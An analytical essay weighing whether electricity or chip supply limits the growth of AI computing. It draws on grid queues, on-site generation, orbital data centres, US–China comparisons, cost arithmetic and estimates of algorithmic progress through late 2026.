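| Connect a power plant to a US grid (median, 2023) | 55 months | Gillett |
| Complete new transmission lines | 5 to 10 years | Wood Mackenzie, in ITPro |

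A company that needs new power plants and transmission lines could wait longer for them than a chipmaker takes to build a factory. So Patel's argument depends on companies finding ways to bypass the grid.

### Ways around the grid

In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The earlier paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had identified power as the most likely obstacle by 2030. Patel agrees with the newer article, arguing that there are many ways to generate electricity but only one way to make an advanced chip. Electricity is also a small enough part of the cost of computing that companies can afford to generate it inefficiently.

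Most of them start with behind-the-meter power, which a company generates on its own site. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the developer Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant at Abilene because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power. Other developers use modified aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries, and one site in New Jersey runs on ship engines. Patel tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. He expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to be behind the meter. As with the queue in Texas, some of these orders may be for projects that developers will never build.

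Wood Mackenzie is more pessimistic. It thinks only the most capable and best-funded companies can build their own power supply beside a data centre. A site's demand can jump or fall almost instantly, and these sudden changes can damage engines and turbines. Batteries can absorb the changes, but this wears them out quickly, and most batteries on sale respond too slowly. The site also needs backup for when its generators fail, which often means asking for a grid connection after all.

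Flexible demand would make better use of the existing grid. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days of summer, so part of it is idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that with enough batteries or backup generators to cover those peaks, data centres could use another 20% of the American grid, or about 200 gigawatts. He concedes that the rules would be hard to change. The 20% is also an upper figure, since spare capacity in one region may be no use to a data centre in another.

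Texas had begun to try this before the pause. In May regulators approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant in Freestone County, on condition that it can cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. McEntush describes a stricter rule, under which a site beside a wind farm in Armstrong County must be able to shed its whole load. According to Wood Mackenzie, grid operators see such agreements as a stopgap until they can build more transmission. When a site has to cut its demand, a training run can save its progress and stop for an hour, but a service that answers people's questions needs to send those questions to another site.

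Developers can also split a training run across several sites and combine the updates from each copy of the model, so that no single grid has to supply all the power. In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, with each site needing a little over 0.8 gigawatts on average. They expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before splitting training in this way. If they are right, companies still find it easier to get power for one very large site than to coordinate many smaller ones.

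### Data centres in orbit

Musk proposes leaving the grid altogether by putting data centres in orbit. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive almost constant sunlight, and the data centres would face no local opposition. Patel's main reply is that a satellite needs the same scarce chips as a data centre on land, so moving to space can't increase total computing capacity while chips are the bottleneck.

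Putting chips in orbit would also delay their use. A company would have to test the chips, take the system apart, launch it and get it working again. If that took an extra six months, it would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year working life, and Patel thinks the early months are worth the most. He says about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips have to come out for repair or replacement. On the ground, a technician can often fix one by unplugging it and plugging it back in, but no technician would be available in orbit. Musk replies that chips rarely fail after an initial period, so the company could find the faulty ones before launch. Running the chips through that period on the ground would delay their use further.

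Large models also need fast connections between chips. SpaceX's Starlink satellites exchange data at about 100 gigabits a second, while a single chip of the H100's generation could send about four times as much to other racks, and newer chips send more. Each gigawatt of computing in orbit would also need a square kilometre of radiator.

Patel thinks orbital data centres won't make sense this decade, but will once chips are plentiful and land and power have become the tighter limits. Even on Musk's side of the argument, the solar panels would be much like those on the ground, and the main advantage of space is avoiding permits and queues.

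### Which sits idle?

In autumn 2025 Microsoft complained of idle chips, which points to a shortage of power. In March 2026 Patel said that Google couldn't get enough of its own chips, called TPUs, to fill its data centres. Google filled the space with NVIDIA's chips instead, so its power didn't stay idle for long. But Patel also said that late data centres had kept some cloud companies from delivering all the computing they had promised, which points to a shortage of buildings and power.

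Public totals can't show whether power or chips are in shorter supply. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the chips' rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre, so the estimate includes chips sitting in warehouses as well as those in use. Epoch AI's figures for individual sites likewise give capacity, not the power a site actually draws.

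An H100 that cost its owner about $1.40 an hour to run over five years was renting for as much as $2.40 by March 2026, even though much better chips had come out. The rent covers a place in a powered building as well as the chip, so a shortage of either would raise it, though Patel takes the high rent as a sign that chips are scarce. The price of memory is better evidence about chips because it doesn't include any electricity. It tripled, so components for chips are clearly in short supply. Companies are also choosing on-site generation that costs more than grid power because they can get it sooner, so power delivered on time is in short supply too.

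However, power shortages should usually be briefer and more local than chip shortages. A gigawatt of computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so a company with that many chips waiting for power loses around $1 billion a month. It can therefore afford almost any generator, and it can move the chips to another site. Spending more helps a company much less if it has power but no chips. When Google asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, for more capacity in 2026, it could get perhaps 5% to 10% more, according to Patel.

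By November 2026, Musk's forecast had not clearly come true. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. Even then, some companies could have unused chips if they bought early and their buildings were late. But the industry-wide surplus Musk predicted should have brought prices down.

### Did growth slow?

A serious shortage of power should show up first at the largest sites, which need the most power in one place. In September 2026, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 2019 to 2025, reports that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year. The two studies define a site differently, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

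Computing capacity has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s at a Google site to 300,000 by June 2025, at a site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Computing capacity per unit of power has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches the improvement in chips' energy efficiency.

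Record sites may give too optimistic a picture, because they belong to companies with enough money to get the first turbines and the best land. Smaller developers could be stuck in a queue while the record keeps rising. Broader figures are reassuring but less complete. *AI data centers* reports that Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity, estimated from chip sales, had grown 2.6 times in a year. The capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times, on a measure that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

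Companies might also have built even more with easier access to power, so fast growth doesn't prove that nothing was holding it back. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and planned to have more than 9 by 2029. Meeting that target would require about thirtyfold growth in roughly three years, which a shortage of either power or chips could prevent. The record does rule out the claim that a lack of electricity had already halted the growth of AI computing by late 2026.

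### China and the United States

China and the United States offer a rough natural experiment, because each has plenty of what the other is short of. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity that year, according to Tech Trenches, while the United States added 53 gigawatts, a figure that also includes other kinds of generation and storage. The exact ratio is a poor guide because the figures cover different things and wind and solar farms produce well below their maximum most of the time, but China is clearly building much more.

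The position is reversed for advanced chips. The United States restricts exports to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is especially short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even as that gap narrows, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte is likely to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.

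The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, is in Tennessee, although we would expect China to have larger data centres than the United States if electricity mattered most. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that computing capacity, despite the difficulties of the American grid.

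The Horinger site also shows how far power can make up for worse chips. It has about 2.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100's worth of computing, while an actual H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts by Epoch AI's ratios for servers and networks. Cheap, plentiful electricity lets Huawei use the less efficient chips it can get, but doesn't increase the number available to it.

Several other differences between the countries complicate the comparison. China's shortage of chips is partly the result of American policy, so we can't infer from it which input would be scarcer if both were traded freely. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and Patel says Chinese companies have not built on the same scale. Chinese chips come with unreliable and poorly documented software, which Epoch AI cites as a reason Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. A single site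 also may not represent the country. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, and it could be missing a large Chinese one.

The experiment also doesn't rule out power as a bottleneck in America. Chips could be the limit in China while grid connections are the limit in Virginia or Texas. But we can compare how much damage each shortage has done. China's surplus of electricity has not made up for its lack of chips, whereas American companies have continued to set records even though the grid can't keep up with their demand.

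A change in export rules would be a better test. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, successors to the H100, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that many chips arrived and Chinese companies had them running within months, that would be strong evidence that a lack of chips had been holding China back, since little else would have changed.

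## Accounts of cost and progress: how much more energy would buy

Suppose the queues for power disappeared and electricity became free. A company with a fixed budget could then spend the money it had been paying for electricity on more computing. How much more it could buy would depend on electricity's share of its budget.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Patel puts energy at 10% to 15% of the cost of a cluster of AI chips. He thinks the share might reach 30% if companies moved to more specialised chips and NVIDIA's profit margin fell from its current level of over 70%. In his own example, an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years and would cost $1.50 if the price of power doubled. That implies power costs about 10 cents an hour, or 7% of the total, which is below his estimate.

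The difference may come from how heavily the chip is used. With its share of the servers, networks and cooling, an H100 draws up to about 1.7 kilowatts. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 14 cents an hour, or 10% of the total. If the chip averages 70% of that power, the cost falls to 10 cents an hour.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, servers make up 60% of that cost and energy about 7%.

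If electricity makes up a share *s* of the cost of computing, free electricity would let the same budget buy 1/(1 − *s*) times as much computing. That is 11% more at a share of 10%, and 43% more at a share of 30%. Even if every data centre could get electricity at Exowatt's target price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, the same budget would buy nearly 10% more computing at the 10% share.

theCUBE Research calls the low percentage "a trap", partly because the price of the chips dominates the total. This is a fair point about a company that has already paid for its servers, since energy makes up about 18% of its remaining costs. But that company can't turn a smaller electricity bill into more computing unless it buys more servers, and then their price counts again.

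### What a kilowatt-hour is worth in a queue

Electricity is worth more than its price to a company that can't get any. A gigawatt of computing uses about 10 terawatt-hours a year, including cooling, so if it rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, each kilowatt-hour brings in $1.00 to $1.30. A company with finished chips and no power could pay more than ten times the usual price for electricity and still earn more than by leaving the chips idle.

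Companies can avoid the queue by paying more for generators. In Patel's interview, an efficient gas plant is priced at $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity. Patel says a company could pay as much as $3,500 for other generators and add only a few cents an hour to the cost of a chip. His estimate roughly matches the arithmetic. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, so the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3,400, or 8 cents an hour over five years, and less if the generator outlasts the chip.

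On these figures, avoiding the queue adds about 6% to the cost of computing, excluding any difference in fuel costs. Only companies that can get a generator and permission to run it can do this. For the others, electricity's small share of the cost doesn't help, and more supply could be worth far more than the 11% implies.

### If chips became cheap

Altman expects electricity's share of AI's cost to grow. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" and that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. Luccioni (2025), in *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, quotes the remark critically and connects it to Silicon Valley's pursuit of AGI through bigger systems.

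In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and use the output to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expects that labour would then add little to the price of a chip, and that the electricity to run it would become the main expense.

For this to happen, everything else would have to become far cheaper. If electricity is 10% of the total today, the other costs would have to fall ninefold before it made up half, and 81-fold before it made up 90%, assuming the price of electricity stayed the same. But that price would probably fall too, because robots that can build a chip factory can presumably build solar panels and power stations, and much of the cost of electricity comes from building things. Patel considers the supply chains for power much simpler than those for chips, which suggests that robots might be able to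 build power stations before chip factories. Altman's forecast is compatible with electricity being a minor cost now, and it could still prove right in the long run if land or fuel stayed expensive after robots had made everything else cheap.

### One machine or a large population

In their exchange on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes and Cannell were answering different questions. Byrnes argued that one machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would be cheap to run, at $2 an hour if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell argued that the world could power only 250 million such machines. He put the world's output at 5 terawatts, which is roughly right as a ceiling for electricity but far too low for energy of all kinds.

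The table repeats both calculations for a machine that needs only one H100 and for one that needs a million times the brain's power.

| Power compared with a brain | Power per machine | Electricity per hour | Machines on 5 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 times (one H100) | 700 W | 7 cents | 7 billion |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | 250 million |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 MW | $2,000 | 250,000 |

Even in the last row, electricity is hardly an obstacle to building the first machine that matches a person. The machine would use a fiftieth of the power of a gigawatt site and cost about $17.5 million a year in electricity, which a large laboratory would gladly pay. If nobody can build one, the reason must be something other than electricity.

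For a large population of machines, what extra energy would buy depends almost entirely on efficiency. With more than all of today's electricity, the world could run nearly one machine per person if each drew 700 watts, but only one for every 32 people if each drew 20 kilowatts. Altman's remark at the Senate hearing was about abundance, so it concerns a population, and his case is much stronger there than it would be for the first machine.

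Even for a population of machines, electricity would be the smaller expense. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, a 20-kilowatt machine costs about $19 an hour in total, compared with Byrnes's $2 for electricity alone. Running 250 million of them would cost over $42 trillion a year, more than a third of the world's economic output. Ten million would need 200 gigawatts, which is about 6% of today's electricity supply and equal to Patel's ceiling for the power drawn by one year's production of AI chips around 2030. An operator who wanted that many would run into shortages of both chips and electricity.

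### Where the growth in training came from

The cost figures describe computing at a given moment. But the power used for training has grown a great deal over several years, so we should ask how much of AI's progress came from that growth.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If power doubled and chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year, those two changes would account for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of about 1.8 would come from longer runs, lower precision and better utilisation (chips spending more of their time calculating). Because the factors multiply, the last column of the table gives each one's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

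| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More power | 2 | 43% |
| More efficient chips | 1.4 | 21% |
| Longer runs, lower precision, better utilisation | 1.8 | 36% |

With the growth rates Epoch AI uses in *Scaling Intelligence*, the remainder is only 1.3 to 1.6, and longer runs alone could account for most or all of it.

Power is the largest single factor in the table, which supports the energy claim. If power had stayed flat for four years, compute would have grown about 39-fold instead of 625-fold, compared with about 163-fold if chip efficiency had stayed flat. But companies used more power mainly because they installed more chips. Since doubling power usually means roughly doubling the number of chips, this kind of accounting can't separate the two.

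Growth in training compute may depend more on power in future. Many training runs already last more than 100 days, and laboratories don't want to wait much longer for a model that a rival may overtake. Epoch AI expects the length of runs to grow by only 10% to 20% a year until 2030. Utilisation is also limited, since it can't exceed 100%. To keep compute growing at its old rate, rather than let it slow, laboratories would have to multiply the power they use by 2.2 to 2.9 each year, and the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

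### How fast methods improve

Measures of compute growth exclude algorithmic efficiency, which also rises every year. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a model that took 100 gigawatt-hours to train will take about 33 on the same chips, or 10 if they become ten times as efficient.

Researchers have several ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. One is to find the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and measure the decline from one to the next. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. It uses scores from a combined index of benchmarks and draws a separate line for each level of performance. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction per year. An average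 weighted by the author's judgement of each level gives about 60-fold, which would halve the compute needed every two months.

These trend lines often rest on very few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an absurd example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. But the saving came from the two companies using different methods at the same time, not from a month of progress.

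Another approach is to fit an equation relating performance to compute and release date across many models. This uses more of the data, but it usually assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that this assumption could make an estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

The next table lists the main estimates. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper is the standard reference. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from different tests on a common scale and uses both approaches.

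| Source | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted equation | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty, but all are very wide. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all about 3-fold to 4-fold. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

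The high figures may be overestimates. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it better at anything else. A new model can also learn from the output of an older, larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of its compute to train, not counting the compute spent on the larger model itself. Most of these estimates therefore measure how quickly developers can match performance that an earlier model has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

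Even on the low estimates, better methods are a serious alternative to more energy. The next table shows how many months of progress in methods would give the same benefit as a given increase in compute.

| Increase in compute | Months at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (free electricity, 10% share) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 43% (free electricity, 30% share) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
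| Twice as much power and twice as many chips | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

At the slowest of these rates and today's electricity prices, making electricity free would help as much as about five weeks of research. Doubling the power, with enough chips to use it, would help as much as nearly eight months of research, and a laboratory trying to stay ahead of its rivals would want both.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

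OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, although it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Epoch AI's explanation is a change in method. In post-training, which follows pre-training, a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Until about September 2024, most laboratories used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason step by step, and post-training became far more productive. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that a laboratory could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, cutting pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, while keeping post-training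 at $2 million, reduces total spending to about a ninth.

If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. H100s running at 35% of their peak would have used about 560 gigawatt-hours to do this, counting only the chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain why OpenAI changed course.

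The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest models would have used about 56 times as much as GPT-4. The largest models were often not the best, so the rapid growth in compute and power described earlier produced less progress than it seems.

But Epoch AI doesn't think the saving will last. Post-training started at about 1% of the total compute and has grown perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, after eight months it would use as much compute as pre-training, and any further growth would be expensive. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a good estimate of its training compute would test the prediction.

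GPT-5's final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used to develop it. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including that run, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

### Better methods need computing too

That spending can support a strong argument for the energy claim. If the experiments that produce better methods need more power, some of the progress credited to ideas is due to energy.

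Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to final training runs for released models. The figure was 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The shares of actual computing operations may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments often leave chips idle.

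Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments than leaders because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Small experiments cannot replace large ones if a method's value depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests this by comparing modern transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a running memory. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold.

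Measured logarithmically, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain from better methods at the scale of the largest models in 2023. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more text with the same compute. On this account, a few good ideas brought larger gains as laboratories used more compute. At 10^16 operations, ten years of better methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the paper's estimate of a 32-fold gain from hardware.

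The evidence for the largest scales is weak. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 requires extending the trend by five powers of ten. They also didn't measure the effect of better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever algorithms would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers would have run fewer experiments and wasted their time on small manual adjustments. This seems plausible, since trial and error produces many ideas that look obvious afterwards. But the claim can't be tested directly, so it's hard to say how many of those ideas would have come anyway.

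Even if the argument is right, it supports a need for computing much more than a need for electricity. On Patel's lower figure, OpenAI would have spent about $500 million of its $5 billion on energy. If electricity had been free, that money would have paid for 11% more experiments. To run twice as many, OpenAI would have needed roughly twice as many chips, or better ones, as well as the power for them.

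### Missing ideas and missing data

All of these calculations assume that today's methods, with steady improvements, will lead to a machine as capable as a person. Some prominent researchers doubt this. If they are right, a laboratory with unlimited power and chips could still fail to build one.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine that learns a "world model" by watching what happens around it. It would predict the results of an action in broad terms, ignoring unpredictable details, and choose the action with the best expected result. A driver, for example, has to predict where the car ahead will go but not how the leaves beside the road will move.

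LeCun also thinks language models learn from the wrong data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A child needs far fewer words than a model does, and LeCun attributes this partly to how much the child learns from seeing, which is knowledge that more electricity wouldn't add to the text.

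Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is less pessimistic about language models. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said AGI was still about a decade away. He thought agents lacked several abilities, including the ability to keep learning after training ends. He also criticised how models learn to reason. A model may take hundreds of steps to solve a problem and get a single mark at the end, and training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. He thought researchers could solve these problems but would need years.

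Altman thinks less is missing. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that the insights behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 "will take us very far", and that the least likely part of the work is over. His belief that energy will limit AI depends on this, because if important ideas are still missing, progress depends first on finding them.

The results of 2026 weigh against LeCun's view more than Karpathy's. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Critics had thought language models couldn't manage this kind of adaptation. LeCun could fairly answer that a simple game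 is much easier to predict than a kitchen or a street.

The foundation also tested the same model with OpenAI software that manages the model's context during long tasks, and the score rose to 99.9%. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and the higher one may have taken more computation. Still, the model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the improvement came from using them better. The result also suggests that good software can partly make up for the inability to keep learning that Karpathy described.

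Research is a harder test, because nobody knows the answer in advance. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and agents built on newer models may do better. For now, the outcome fits Karpathy's view that agents can do a great deal of skilled work but still lack something a good researcher has.
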